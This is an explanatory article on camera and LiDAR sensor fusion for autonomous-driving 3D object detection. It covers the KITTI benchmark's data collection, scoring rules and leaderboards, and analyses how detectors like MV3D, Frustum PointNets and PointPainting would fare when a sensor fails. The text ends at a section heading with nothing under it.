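# Camera and LiDAR fusion for autonomous driving: the KITTI benchmark and what happens when a sensor degrades

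## How cameras and LiDAR see a road, and why they are combined

A self-driving vehicle has to know where the cars, pedestrians and cyclists around it are before it can plan a path between them. Researchers call the task of locating them 3D object detection. A program called a detector takes the sensor data from one moment and outputs a list of objects, each with a class, a confidence score, and a 3D box that gives its position in metres, its length, width and height, and its heading. Detectors today are neural networks that use camera images, LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses), or both. Combining the two in one detector is called sensor fusion.

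Much of the evidence about fusion comes from KITTI, a public dataset described in *Vision meets Robotics*. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues drove a Volkswagen station wagon with cameras and a laser scanner around Karlsruhe in daytime on five days in September and October 2011, and labelled the road users in front of the car with 3D boxes. The boxes have only one angle, the heading, because the team assumed that vehicles neither tilt nor roll much. The sensors' specifications are public, so KITTI's car is convenient for calculations.

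### What each sensor measures

A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction, but not the distance to the objects in view. KITTI's images have about half a million pixels after correction and cropping, enough to show the texture of a jacket or the colour of a brake light.

LiDAR measures distance directly from the flight time of a laser pulse, as *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) describes. The light travels out and back, so the distance is the speed of light times the elapsed time, divided by two. An echo from a car 10 m away returns after about 67 nanoseconds, and one from 50 m after about 334. KITTI's scanner, a Velodyne HDL-64E, has 64 lasers at fixed vertical angles on a head that spins ten times a second. Its distances are accurate to about 2 cm. Each turn produces a point cloud of around 120,000 points, each with three coordinates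 and a reflectance value for the strength of the echo.

### From a laser point to a pixel

To use both sensors on the same car, software must know which pixel each laser point belongs to. Geiger and colleagues give the projection as

y = P · R · T · x

Here x is the laser point in the scanner's coordinates (metres forward, left and up, with a 1 appended). T is a rigid transform, a rotation and a shift, that converts the point to a reference camera's coordinates. R is a small rotation that aligns the image planes of KITTI's four cameras. P is the chosen camera's projection matrix, which contains its focal length in pixels and its image centre. Dividing the first two of the three numbers in y by the third gives the pixel's column and row.

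A Python file on GitHub, *calibs.py*, reproduces KITTI's matrices for each recording day. The matrices for 26 September can be used to project a point 20 m ahead of the scanner, 2 m to its left and 1 m below it into the image. The scanner is 1.73 m above the road, so the point is at about the height of a car's bumper. T puts the point 1.85 m to the left of the reference camera, 1.22 m below it and 19.73 m in front of it. Applying R and P then gives roughly 10,629, 4,242 and 19.72. Dividing the first two numbers by the third puts the point at column 539, row 215 of an image 1,242 pixels wide and 375 high.

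A point 30 m ahead, 3 m to the left and 1.5 m below the scanner lands at column 539, row 216. It is 10 m farther away than the previous point but only one row from it in the image, because the division removes the distance. A camera-only detector has to estimate distance from indirect clues such as apparent size, which quickly become less precise as distance grows. With KITTI's focal length that day, 721.5 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall is 108 pixels tall in the image at 10 m and about 22 at 50 m. A one-pixel error in that height shifts the distance estimate by about 10 cm at 10 m, but by about 2.4 m at 50 m.

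The projection is only as accurate as T. If the scanner moves slightly on its mount and nobody recalibrates it, points land on the wrong pixels. This kind of calibration error has its own literature.

### Why LiDAR runs out of points

The laser beams leave the scanner at fixed angles, so the gaps between them widen with distance. At ten turns a second, each laser fires once every 0.1728 degrees, according to a table in Velodyne's *HDL-64E S2 and S2.1 User's Manual and Programming Guide*. Geiger and colleagues list 0.09 degrees, as does the manual's specification page, but that value fits the scanner only at about five turns a second and would imply about 256,000 points per turn, twice what KITTI's scans contain. The 64 beams span 26.8 degrees vertically, with an average spacing of 0.42 degrees.

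The rear of a car is about 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high. At 10 m it spans 9.1 by 8.6 degrees, enough for 53 columns and about 20 rows of LiDAR points, or roughly 1,100 in total. At 50 m it spans 1.8 by 1.7 degrees and receives about 43 points, about 1/25 as many.

The number of pixels on a car falls with distance at the same rate as the number of laser points. The same rear covers about 12,500 pixels at 10 m and 500 at 50 m, which is between eleven and twelve pixels per laser point at either distance. At 50 m, 500 pixels are usually still enough to recognise a car, but 43 laser points are a borderline case. Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, labelled vehicles and bicycles in scans from four roadside LiDARs and accepted an object only if it held at least 40 points. Below that, it looked like a sparse moving cluster, and they could not reliably determine its extent, position or heading.

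The calculation is a little crude because the HDL-64E's beams are unevenly spaced, with the upper 32 a third of a degree apart and the lower 32 half a degree apart. A car at 50 m on a flat road lies entirely among the upper beams, so five beams cross it instead of four and it gets 50-odd points. Cui and colleagues argue more generally that a beam helps only if it crosses the object. They estimate that an 80-beam scanner with even spacing would put about a third as many beams on a target as the real 80-beam model, which concentrates its beams where roadside traffic is.

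Real cars mostly return fewer points than the geometry predicts. At 75 m the predicted number is 19, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Faraway-Frustum*, found that KITTI's cars beyond 75 m average ten or fewer. Other vehicles hide parts of them, and dark paint and glass return little light. *P2B* (2020), a paper on tracking objects in point clouds, found fewer than 50 points on about 34% of KITTI's cars. Zhang and colleagues also tested how having so few points affected the best detectors of the time, and found that their mean scores fell almost to zero for objects beyond 60 m.

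### Darkness, fog and snow

A camera depends on light from elsewhere. At night it gets too little, and a low sun can flood it. LiDAR brings its own light and works about as well in the dark as by day, though it records no colour. Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, a review of fusion methods, rate cameras medium at night and poor in rain, and LiDAR high and medium. For fog they rate both sensors poor. This is awkward for anyone who wants one sensor to cover for the other, because fog degrades both at once. (The sensor they rate highly in fog is radar, whose resolution is much coarser.)

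Fog droplets scatter light back to a LiDAR, which creates points where there is no object, and they weaken the echoes from objects behind them. Ordinary LiDARs report only the two or three strongest echoes per laser ray, so they can miss a weak echo from a car. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by blowing artificial fog between a LiDAR and vehicles 10 to 20 m away. In their hardest condition, where the fog left less than 40% of the vehicles' normal echo strength, the vehicle's echo was among the three strongest for only 34.9% of the rays. They deliberately placed the fog directly in front of the vehicles, so this is probably worse than a typical foggy drive.

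Falling snow causes similar problems. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) lists false points from the flakes, objects hidden behind them, and weakened echoes. Spray from the tyres of the vehicle ahead is also a cloud of droplets, so it should have much the same effect.

### Where a detector can merge the data

Engineers sort fusion methods by the stage at which the two data streams meet.

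- Early fusion merges the raw data, for instance by giving each laser point the colour of the pixel it projects to, and feeds the result to a single network.
- Feature-level fusion runs a separate network on each sensor's data, merges the arrays of numbers (features) that those networks compute, and derives the boxes from the merged array.
- Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor and merges the two finished lists of boxes.

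Some methods, such as PointPainting, don't fit neatly into one category. PointPainting first runs a network over the image to classify each pixel, then attaches those class scores to the laser points. Wei and colleagues note that some researchers count it as early fusion and others place it between early and feature-level fusion. Their review and *TriLICT* (2026), a paper on fusing LiDAR and camera images, both report that feature-level fusion is the dominant approach.

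The fusion stage matters a good deal when a sensor fails. In late fusion, if the LiDAR stops returning data, the camera's detector still produces its list of objects, and the merging step only has to handle one empty list. In early or feature-level fusion, the later layers of the network receive input unlike anything in their training data, and their output boxes are unpredictable. The drawback of late fusion is that, even when both sensors work, it misses a distant cyclist who is too faint for either detector to report, even if the two faint signals together would have been enough.

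### Scoring a detector

Researchers measure how well a predicted box fits the real one by intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If a detector gets the size and heading of a 4 m long car exactly right but places it 0.7 m too far forward, the boxes share 3.3 m of length and together cover 4.7 m. The IoU is then 0.70, just enough to count as a correct detection under KITTI's threshold for cars. A sideways error of only 28 cm lowers the IoU to the same value. A camera-only estimate that is 2.4 m off along the car's length has an IoU of 0.25, so it doesn't count as correct even if the car is clearly visible in the image.

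Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it found. Both depend on how many of its low-confidence boxes one accepts, so researchers go down the list from the most confident box and work out both at each step. Take a scene with four real cars, a detector that outputs five boxes, and an IoU threshold of 0.7:

| Confidence | IoU with nearest car | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
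|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.88 | correct | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | correct | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | wrong | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | 0.74 | correct | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.40 | 0.00 | wrong | 3/5 | 3/4 |

Average precision (AP) condenses this into one number. It is the average, over a set of recall levels, of the best precision the detector reaches at each level or a higher one. With four levels, these precisions are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0 (the detector never finds the fourth car), so AP is 0.69, or 69%. Benchmarks use the same procedure with more levels. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over object classes.

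The third box in the table is on a real car but fits it poorly, so it counts as both a wrong detection and a missed car. If the overlap threshold is lowered to 0.4, the box becomes correct, the detector finds all four cars before its first error, and AP rises to 100%. An AP figure therefore means little without its threshold. AP also pools near and far objects, which is how detectors could have excellent KITTI scores in 2020 and still find almost nothing beyond 60 m.

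### Two reasons to fuse, and two kinds of test

The first reason for fusion is accuracy. Cameras capture dense appearance but give poor depth, while LiDAR gives precise depth but few points. *SARFusion* (2026), which proposes a fusion detector, cites these complementary limits as the motivation for combining the two sensors. The second reason is redundancy, the hope that a vehicle can keep driving, or at least stop safely, on one sensor when the other fails.

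Accuracy and redundancy are separate benefits of combining cameras and LiDAR, and they have nearly opposite requirements. Accuracy improves most when each sensor supplies what the other lacks, while redundancy requires each sensor to be good enough alone, even at the tasks it is bad at. Suppose detector A scores 85 AP with both sensors working and 10 with the camera alone, while detector B scores 82 and 45. A ranking on undisturbed data puts A first and doesn't show that B is much better when the LiDAR fails.

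In *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) list noise interference as a limitation of fusion methods, so bad data from one sensor may spoil good data from the other. They still conclude from their comparisons that detectors using both sensors are more robust overall. They treat accuracy and robustness as separate properties, and compare each detector's AP on clean data with its AP on the same data after simulated faults. A more useful test of redundancy is to compare a fusion detector that has one sensor broken with a detector built only for the surviving sensor. If the single-sensor detector scores higher, fusion has made detection worse under that fault.

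Tests on recordings made in real bad weather can mislead. Yang and Bos took five LiDAR detectors trained on clear-weather KITTI and ran them on snowy recordings from Michigan, and AP went up as the snow got heavier. The snowflakes still hurt detection, since filtering them out of the point clouds raised AP by 6.72% on average. But the cars in the heavier-snow scans had more laser points on them, perhaps because settled snow makes a car larger and reflects laser light more evenly than paint does, and this outweighed the harm. Simulated faults avoid this problem because researchers can score the same scene with and without the fault, but the results then depend on how accurately the fault is modelled.

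## The KITTI benchmark: what was recorded and how detectors are scored

KITTI is both a set of recordings and a contest. Research groups train a detector on the labelled recordings, run it on others whose labels only the organisers have, and upload the resulting boxes to a server that computes average precision (AP). The name combines the initials of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, which funded the project.

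### The car and the recordings

The station wagon carried two grayscale cameras, two colour cameras, the Velodyne scanner, and a satellite positioning unit with motion sensors. Geiger and colleagues used both kinds of camera because colour cameras resolve less detail and are less sensitive to light. They recorded six hours of traffic in the city, on country roads and on motorways, and published about a quarter of the recordings as raw data.

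A contact under the scanner's rotating head triggered the cameras whenever the lasers faced forward, so each image is paired with one turn of the scanner. The timing matches exactly only straight ahead. One turn takes 100 milliseconds, and the edges of KITTI's images lie about 41 degrees off centre, so the lasers pass them about 11 milliseconds before or after the cameras fire. A car crossing there at 50 km/h moves 16 cm in that time. The team used the positioning unit to correct the scans for the recording car's own motion, but this can't correct for the motion of other road users.

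The KITTI team recalibrated the sensors after every day of recording, even though nobody had altered the setup in between. An ordinary car is unlikely to be recalibrated that often. *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, 2012), which introduced the benchmark, describes the procedure. The team put checkerboards on the walls of their garage, photographed them, and used software to compute the camera parameters. To align the scanner with the cameras, they picked matching points in the laser scan and the image by hand, because the automatic methods of the time weren't accurate enough.

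### How people drew the boxes

The team hired annotators instead of using online crowd workers. A purpose-built program showed them the laser points together with the camera images, and they fitted 3D boxes to cars, vans, trucks, trams, pedestrians and cyclists. They also marked each object as visible, partly hidden, fully hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. According to the changelog on KITTI's website, crowd workers later corrected the occlusion marks and the 2D boxes in the raw recordings.

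The annotators labelled only what was visible to the reference camera. The scanner covers all 360 degrees, but an image covers only about 81, so more than three quarters of each scan has no labels. KITTI therefore can't test whether a detector finds cars beside or behind the recording vehicle.

Annotators also used the LiDAR to make the labels, drawing each box around the laser points. This gives detectors that receive the same points an advantage over camera-only detectors, whose measured error may come partly from small disagreements between the two sensors. Labeling this way is convenient for tests that damage the LiDAR data afterwards, since the labels still come from the undamaged scan.

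### Which images went into the benchmark

From about three terabytes of recordings, the team picked the detection images with a greedy algorithm, one that adds the best remaining image at each step and never reconsiders. Starting from an empty set X, it repeats

X ← X ∪ argmax over x of [ α · noc(x) + (1/C) · Σ H_c(X ∪ x) ]

Here noc(x) is the number of unoccluded objects in image x, C is the number of object classes, and α is a weight. H_c is the entropy of the headings of class c, which measures how evenly they spread over a set of directions (16 for cars, 8 for pedestrians). The entropy for cars is zero if every car in the set faces the same way, and reaches its maximum of 4 bits if the cars spread evenly over the 16 directions. An image of a junction with six unoccluded cars pointing different ways will therefore enter the set well before an image of a motorway with one half-hidden car.

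This was a sensible way to get many varied objects from a limited number of images, but it also means KITTI contains more clear views than ordinary driving does. The formula has no term for poor light, hidden objects or cars with few laser points, the cases where a second sensor would help most.

The benchmark has 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images, with 80,256 labelled objects in total, or just over five per image, according to KITTI's rules page, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*. Each image has a matching LiDAR scan, which the team released in November 2012, half a year after the images. No driving sequence contributes images to both sets. Otherwise, a detector could be trained on an image of a parked car and tested on an image of the same car taken a second later.

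### Hidden test labels and the validation split

The organisers publish the labels for the training images but not for the test images, so a group that wants an official score has to send its predictions to the server. *Multistream Network for LiDAR and Camera-based 3D Object Detection in Outdoor Scenes* (2025) describes this process for its own fusion detector. For everyday experiments, researchers usually split the 7,481 training images into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation, and compute AP themselves on the validation images.

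Validation scores tend to be higher than test scores. ViKIENet-R, a fusion detector from 2025, has a 3D AP of 89.52% for cars at the moderate level on the validation images and 86.04% on the test server. Part of the gap could come from design choices that researchers make while watching the validation score, and part from differences between the two sets of images. This gap of about 3.5 points is larger than the differences between leading detectors, so a validation score from one paper isn't comparable with a test score from another.

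Submission rules protect the test set from similar tuning. From June 2012 groups had to wait 72 hours between submissions, and since July 2016 they have been limited to three a month. The organisers later restricted the server to new methods intended for a peer-reviewed paper. Student projects and minor modifications must be evaluated on a split of the training set, and the organisers regularly delete entries that are still anonymous or have no paper after six months.

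### Difficulty levels, and the cars that don't count

KITTI defines three difficulty levels by an object's height in the image, how much of it other objects hide, and how much of it lies outside the image (truncation). The last column below adds the distance at which a car 1.5 m tall shrinks to the minimum height, given the focal length of about 720 pixels.

| Level | Minimum height in the image | Most occlusion allowed | Most truncation allowed | Farthest 1.5 m tall car |
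|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 pixels | fully visible | 15% | 27 m |
| Moderate | 25 pixels | partly occluded | 30% | 43 m |
| Hard | 25 pixels | difficult to see | 50% | 43 m |

The organisers rank every method by its moderate score. They give the hard score only for reference, because people failed to recognise about 2% of the hard boxes, so no detector can be expected to find more than 98% of them.

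The distance in the last column is the focal length times the car's height divided by the pixel limit: 720 × 1.5 / 25 = 43.2 m. Cars beyond that distance don't affect the score, whether or not the detector finds them. The server also ignores predicted boxes that are too small, so distant false alarms don't lower the score. At 60 m a car is 18 pixels tall, so the near-zero scores that Zhang and colleagues measured beyond 60 m had no effect on those detectors' official rankings.

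If one second passes before the brakes act and the car then slows at 8 m/s², a hard stop on dry asphalt, 43 m is enough to stop from about 70 km/h, so the limit is reasonable for the city streets where the team did much of its driving. From 100 km/h, the car needs 76 m, 28 m during the delay and 48 m while braking. On a wet road, braking at 5 m/s², it needs about 105 m. A detector could have a perfect score at KITTI's moderate level and still detect a stationary car on a fast road too late to stop for it.

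The height limit does not suit LiDAR well because it depends on the camera's lens. A LiDAR-only detector is tested on a car out to 43 m and on a person 1.8 m tall out to about 52 m, even though the person returns far fewer laser points.

### How far off a box may be

For 3D boxes, KITTI requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. If a predicted box is correct except for a shift of d along a car of length L, its IoU is (L − d) / (L + d), which falls to 0.7 at d = 0.176 × L. The same formula applies to sideways shifts, with width in place of length. For a typical KITTI car, 3.9 m long and 1.6 m wide, the limits are 0.69 m lengthwise or 0.28 m sideways.

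Those limits assume an error in a single direction. When the box is off in several directions, the fractions of overlap in each direction multiply, and the two boxes must still share at least 82% of the car's volume (0.82 / (2 − 0.82) is about 0.7). A box that is off by 24 cm lengthwise, 10 cm sideways and 9 cm vertically just reaches this limit, as does a centred box that is 13% too large in each dimension.

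The overlap threshold of 0.5 for pedestrians is less lenient than it looks. It allows the predicted box to shift by a third of the object's size, which for a person 0.6 m wide is 20 cm sideways, less than the shift allowed for a car.

A 2D score penalizes distance errors much less, because they barely change a car's outline in the image. If a detector places a car directly ahead at 21 m when it is at 20 m, the predicted outline is about 5% smaller than the true one, and the 2D IoU is about 0.9. In 3D, the boxes share 2.9 m of length and together cover 4.9 m, so the IoU is 0.59 and the predicted box counts as wrong.

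Because of the hard cut-off, a sensor fault that pushes all of a detector's boxes 30 cm sideways reduces its AP for cars to almost nothing, as if the detector had missed every car. Yet a vehicle could still brake for a car whose box is 30 cm off. To tell these failures apart, experimenters must also report results at a looser threshold or measure the position errors directly.

### How the scoring changed

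The first version of the benchmark had 3D labels but scored boxes in the image. In the 2012 paper, Geiger and colleagues counted a detection as correct if its 2D box overlapped the true one by more than 50%. The server has since required 70% overlap for cars. The paper also introduced average orientation similarity, which gives each correct detection a score of (1 + cos Δ) / 2, where Δ is the error in the heading angle. A detection scores 1 if its heading is exact, 0.5 if it is off by 90° and 0 if it is off by 180°.

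In April 2017 the organisers fixed a bug in how the server treated small boxes. For the easy level, it had removed small objects from the labels but not the matching predictions, so a correct detection of a car 30 pixels tall counted as a false alarm. The 3D and bird's-eye-view evaluations went online on 26 July 2017, after which the server could check whether a detector had placed a car at the right distance.

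The most important later change was to the recall levels at which precision is averaged. The original AP followed an older image-recognition contest, PASCAL VOC, and used 11 levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The zero level is a problem because any correct detection reaches it. A detector that finds only one car out of thousands, with its most confident box, has a precision of 1 at that level and 0 at the other ten, so its AP is 1/11, or 9.1%.

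Counting recall level zero made little difference to a LiDAR detector scoring near 80%, but it could account for up to three quarters of the score of a camera-only detector with a 3D score of, say, 12%. On 8 October 2019 the organisers switched to 40 recall levels, as *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2019), a paper from the street-imagery company Mapillary, had suggested. The levels now run from 1/40 to 1 and leave out zero, so a detector with a single correct box gets 0%. The new measure is often written AP40, as in *AuxDepthNet* (2025), a paper on detection from one camera. Scores computed with the old 11 levels aren't comparable with newer ones, even for the same detector on the same images.

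### Who leads, and on which board

KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation* page links to separate rankings for 2D boxes in the image, 3D boxes, and bird's-eye-view boxes, which ignore height. The same detector can do very differently on each. Sood, Bnalin and Pandey (2026), in *Point Virtual Transformer*, report test-server results for a fusion detector, PointViT V2, which adds estimated 3D points from the camera image to the LiDAR scan. For cars at the moderate level its scores are:

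| Evaluation | AP (%) |
|---|---|
| 2D box in the image | 96.56 |
| Bird's-eye view | 89.67 |
| 3D box | 80.54 |

Its orientation similarity is 96.50, almost the same as its 2D AP, so the detector rarely gets the heading badly wrong. Its AP falls seven points when the box must also be in the right place on the ground, and another nine when the height must fit too. PVT-SSD, the LiDAR-only detector that Sood and colleagues built on, has a lower 2D AP (95.90) but a higher 3D AP (82.29), so adding the camera improved the 2D result and worsened the 3D one. Sood and colleagues blame the estimated points, which are uneven and misplaced at long range.

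In June 2026, ViKIENet led the 2D ranking for cars with 98.06%, followed by LVP with 97.84%. The hundredth entry scored 94.75%, 3.31 points below the first. F-PointNet, a method from 2017, was still 74th with 95.17%. MonoSample, which trains a detector that uses one camera and no LiDAR, was 84th with 95.02%, slightly ahead of PV-RCNN, a well-known LiDAR detector. The 2D ranking is therefore now a poor measure of how much LiDAR helps.

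The highest published score on the 3D board is lower and older. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (October 2025) gives 87.20% for VirConv-S, from 2023, and 86.04% for ViKIENet-R. The website also lists entries without a paper, so an unpublished method may rank above both. Yu, Qiu and Khong (2025), in *ViKIENet*, left VirConv-S out of their comparison because it uses additional training data. They ranked their own detector second among published methods on the 3D board in November 2024.

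| Detector | Year | Sensors | 3D AP for cars, moderate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 2018 | LiDAR | 72.55 |
| PointPillars | 2019 | LiDAR | 74.31 |
| PV-RCNN | 2020 | LiDAR | 81.43 |
| VirConv-S | 2023 | LiDAR and camera | 87.20 |
| ViKIENet-R | 2025 | LiDAR and camera | 86.04 |

Scores rose by almost nine points from 2018 to 2020 and by about six from 2020 to 2023. The best published result had not improved further as of October 2025, so progress on the benchmark seems to have levelled off, though the reasons are less clear. Yu and colleagues found that their remaining errors were often in the depth direction, which is consistent with the arithmetic of the 0.7 threshold. Inexact labels may set a ceiling below 100%, and many groups have moved on to larger datasets. A half-point gain on KITTI is now hard to distinguish from chance.

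The runtimes on the boards are less trustworthy than the AP figures because each group reports its own. The server receives only boxes, so it can't measure how long a detector took. The 2D board lists PointViT V2 at 0.006 seconds per image, while Sood and colleagues give 36 milliseconds on a fast graphics card. Yu and colleagues leave out the time for the network that estimates depth from the image, and so do competing papers. A vehicle at 100 km/h travels another metre before it can react for every extra 36 milliseconds of runtime.

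### What KITTI made possible

Before KITTI, researchers testing 3D detection had to use either real photographs without accurate 3D positions or 3D data from unrealistic settings. Geiger and colleagues provided recordings of real streets with 3D positions in metres, and a server that scored every method by the same rules. They also ran existing methods for related tasks, such as estimating depth from two cameras, and found that some that ranked high on Middlebury, a laboratory dataset, did worse than average on their recordings. They suspected that these methods relied on assumptions that fail outdoors, and that researchers had tuned them too closely to a small set of images.

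Detectors tuned on KITTI may also be overfitted to it, since researchers have worked on the same 7,481 training images since 2012. The test labels are hidden, which makes it hard to tune on the test set directly, but this doesn't show whether a detector works in conditions that neither set contains.

### What its makers left out

The benchmark's test images include no night driving, because recording ended before dark on all five days. According to the 2012 paper, the team also removed scenes with bad illumination, including tunnels, from the depth and motion benchmarks. In 2013 Geiger and colleagues wrote that they planned to record more sequences in difficult lighting, "such as at night, in tunnels, or in the presence of fog or rain".

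The KITTI team also excluded drives without a satellite signal from the dataset. When the positioning unit stopped communicating for about a second, which happened from time to time, they interpolated the missing values and marked them. This is reasonable for a reference dataset, which needs trustworthy positions, but it means researchers received recordings with these faults already removed or repaired.

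Every official KITTI score therefore describes a detector that receives a daytime image and a complete laser scan, aligned to within a few centimetres and a few milliseconds. The server never scores the same detector with one input missing, so an 86% result doesn't show how well the detector would work without the camera or the LiDAR. A group could in principle corrupt the test data and upload the results, but the rules don't allow submissions for that purpose. At three submissions a month, it would also take nine months to test one detector on the 27 simulated faults of KITTI-C, a later benchmark, at a single strength. Researchers who study failing sensors use the validation images instead, where they have the labels and can run as many tests as they like.

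### Larger datasets

KITTI is small by current standards. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, a survey, counts 12 million 3D boxes in the Waymo Open Dataset, published by the robotaxi company Waymo. KITTI's detection benchmark has 80,256 labelled objects, about 150 times fewer. (The survey gives more than 200,000 for KITTI, as does the 2012 paper, which probably counted every labelled frame rather than only the images selected for the benchmark.) nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, has about 1.4 million boxes. It includes night and rain, and its six cameras cover the full circle around the car, so a detector can also be tested with one camera missing and the other five working. nuScenes matches detections to labelled objects by the distance between box centres instead of by IoU, which makes it more tolerant of boxes that are slightly the wrong size.

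Both datasets have far more variety than KITTI, and night scenes naturally degrade the camera images. Neither dataset was recorded with a broken scanner or a misaligned camera, so researchers who want those faults on nuScenes have to simulate them too.

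## Fusion methods ranked on KITTI, from MV3D to ViKIENet

Most fusion detectors in KITTI's 3D ranking work in two stages. The first proposes boxes that might contain objects, and the second classifies each proposal and corrects its box. If the proposals depend on only one sensor, the detector finds nothing when that sensor stops working, even if the other still works.

The groups that designed these detectors tested them with both sensors working, so the effect of losing the camera or LiDAR mostly has to be inferred from the architecture. When a sensor fails, the software can detect that the data are missing and leave them out, or it can process a black image or an empty scan as usual. A black image is the riskier case, because the network's training data contained nothing like it.

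### MV3D: proposals from above, features from three views

*Multi-View 3D Object Detection Network for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2017) describes MV3D, a detector that works in four steps, starting with the LiDAR data.

1. The program flattens the point cloud into a top view, a grid of 10 cm cells that reaches 70.4 m ahead and 40 m to each side. Each cell stores the height of its highest point in each of several horizontal slices, the reflectance of its highest point, and a density value, min(1, log(N+1) / log 64) for N points. A cell with 7 points gets 0.5, and one with 63 or more gets 1.
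2. A proposal network lays boxes of typical sizes (3.9 by 1.6 m for a car) over the grid in two orientations, scores them and adjusts them. It skips every box position that contains no laser points, and keeps the best 300 boxes.
3. The program projects each of the 300 boxes into the top view, a front view of the laser points and the camera image. From each view it cuts out the matching region of the feature map and pools it into a vector of fixed length.
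4. Fusion layers average the three vectors, pass the result through three parallel layers, average again, and repeat. The last layers output the class and the eight corners of the box.

KITTI's server scored only 2D boxes at the time, so Chen and colleagues computed 3D AP on about half of the training images, using the 11-level rule of the time. MV3D scored 62.68% for cars at the moderate level, against 56.60% for a version without the camera image. On the test server, its 2D AP was 87.67% with the image and 79.24% without. After the server began scoring 3D boxes, MV3D's official 3D AP was 62.35%.

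If the LiDAR returned no points, MV3D would output nothing, because every box position would be empty and step 2 would skip them all. In the paper's experiments, a variant that pooled features from the image alone still got its candidate boxes from the LiDAR, as all the variants did. Its score of 68.86% at a looser overlap threshold of 0.5 therefore doesn't show that MV3D can work without LiDAR. Mono3D, which uses only one camera, scored 18.20% at the same threshold.

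A camera that stops sending images should do less damage. To prevent overfitting, Chen and colleagues randomly dropped views during training, so the fusion layers received no camera features in at least a third of the training steps. If the software noticed the failure and left the image out of the average, the network would be working under conditions it had trained on and would probably perform about as well as the version without images. Chen and colleagues did not test this, and the prediction does not apply to a black image that stays in the average.

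### Frustum PointNets: a cone behind each image box

*Frustum PointNets for 3D Object Detection from RGB-D Data* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reversed the order, using the camera first because images have higher resolution than laser scans and 2D detectors were already mature.

An image detector outputs a 2D box and a class for each object. The projection matrix turns each box into a frustum, a slice of space that starts at the camera and widens with distance, and the program keeps only the laser points inside it. A box 58 pixels wide fits a car 1.6 m wide at 20 m, but at 60 m the same frustum is 4.8 m wide. The frustum also collects points from a building behind the car and from a bicycle in front of it.

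A PointNet, a network that takes a list of 3D points instead of a grid, removes these by estimating the probability that each point belongs to the object. The program then moves the origin to the centre of the remaining points. A small network estimates the distance from this origin to the centre of the whole car, most of which may be out of sight, and a final network outputs a correction to the centre, the size and the heading.

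The clean-up steps matter a great deal. Qi and colleagues ran the 3D part on correct 2D boxes and measured the share of cars it boxed with an overlap of at least 0.7. The share was 74.3% with every step in place, 33.5% without the step that separates the car's points from the rest, and 12.5% with that step but without rotating the frustums to a common direction or recentring the points.

On the test server, again with 11 recall levels, the better version scored 70.39% for cars at the moderate level, 8.04 points above MV3D. It also scored 44.89% for pedestrians and 56.77% for cyclists, for which MV3D had no results.

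Frustum PointNets needs both sensors to produce a 3D box. Qi and colleagues report that their 2D detector sometimes missed objects that were in dark lighting or behind other objects, so those objects got no 3D box. A dead camera would therefore leave the detector with no boxes at all, even with a perfect laser scan. With a dead LiDAR, it would still produce 2D boxes with classes, which might be useful for a warning, but the 3D networks would have no points to measure. Needing both sensors makes the design more vulnerable to sensor failure than a detector that uses only one. Qi and colleagues point out that their 3D networks could also work on regions proposed from a top view of the LiDAR points, which would remove the dependence on the camera.

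### PointPainting: class scores on every laser point

By 2019, LiDAR-only detectors led KITTI's car ranking. In *PointPainting*, Vora, Lang and colleagues (2019) found this odd, since adding information shouldn't make a detector worse. As an example of what a camera adds, they described a pedestrian and a signpost 25 m away, which look nearly identical in the LiDAR scan but obviously different in the image.

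PointPainting, by Vora and colleagues, starts with a segmentation network that gives every pixel a score for each of four classes: car, pedestrian, cyclist and background. It then projects each laser point into the image and appends the four scores of the pixel it lands on. Each point, originally three coordinates and a reflectance value, now has eight numbers. A point on a pedestrian's coat might be (20.0, 2.0, −1.0, 0.3, 0.02, 0.95, 0.02, 0.01). An ordinary LiDAR detector then runs on these painted points. Only the detector's input layer has to change, and the paper tests the method with three different detectors.

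The camera network runs first, but all the boxes come from the laser points. The results on KITTI were mixed:

| Test server, moderate level | PointRCNN (LiDAR only) | Painted PointRCNN | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 3D AP (%) | 75.64 | 71.70 | −3.94 |
| Pedestrians, 3D AP (%) | 39.37 | 40.97 | +1.60 |
| Cyclists, 3D AP (%) | 58.82 | 63.78 | +4.96 |

These scores use the 40-level rule, which the organisers introduced a few weeks before the paper came out. Vora and colleagues suspect that the drop for cars comes from overfitting to a validation set of only 784 images. That is plausible, because painting raised PointRCNN's 3D AP for cars by 1.69 points on the usual validation images. On those images, it barely changed the car scores of the other two detectors (−0.18 and +0.02), but it improved the pedestrian scores of all three.

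Wrong segmentation scores did not always cause wrong detections. In one scene, the segmentation gave pedestrian scores to a wall behind some people, and the detector correctly ignored those scores. In another, wrong scores near parked bicycles led the detector to report two cyclists who weren't there.

PointPainting would produce no boxes if the LiDAR failed, because it would have no points to paint. If the camera failed, the result would depend on what replaced the missing segmentation scores. Setting all four scores to zero would give the detector an input that probably never appeared in training. A black image might be worse, since the segmentation network could label everything as background, and the detector has learned that points painted as background rarely belong to a car. The safest fallback would be to keep a copy of the original unpainted detector on board and switch to it. This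 is easy to arrange because the two detectors are nearly identical, but it only helps if the vehicle detects the camera failure.

### Why detectors without a camera stayed ahead

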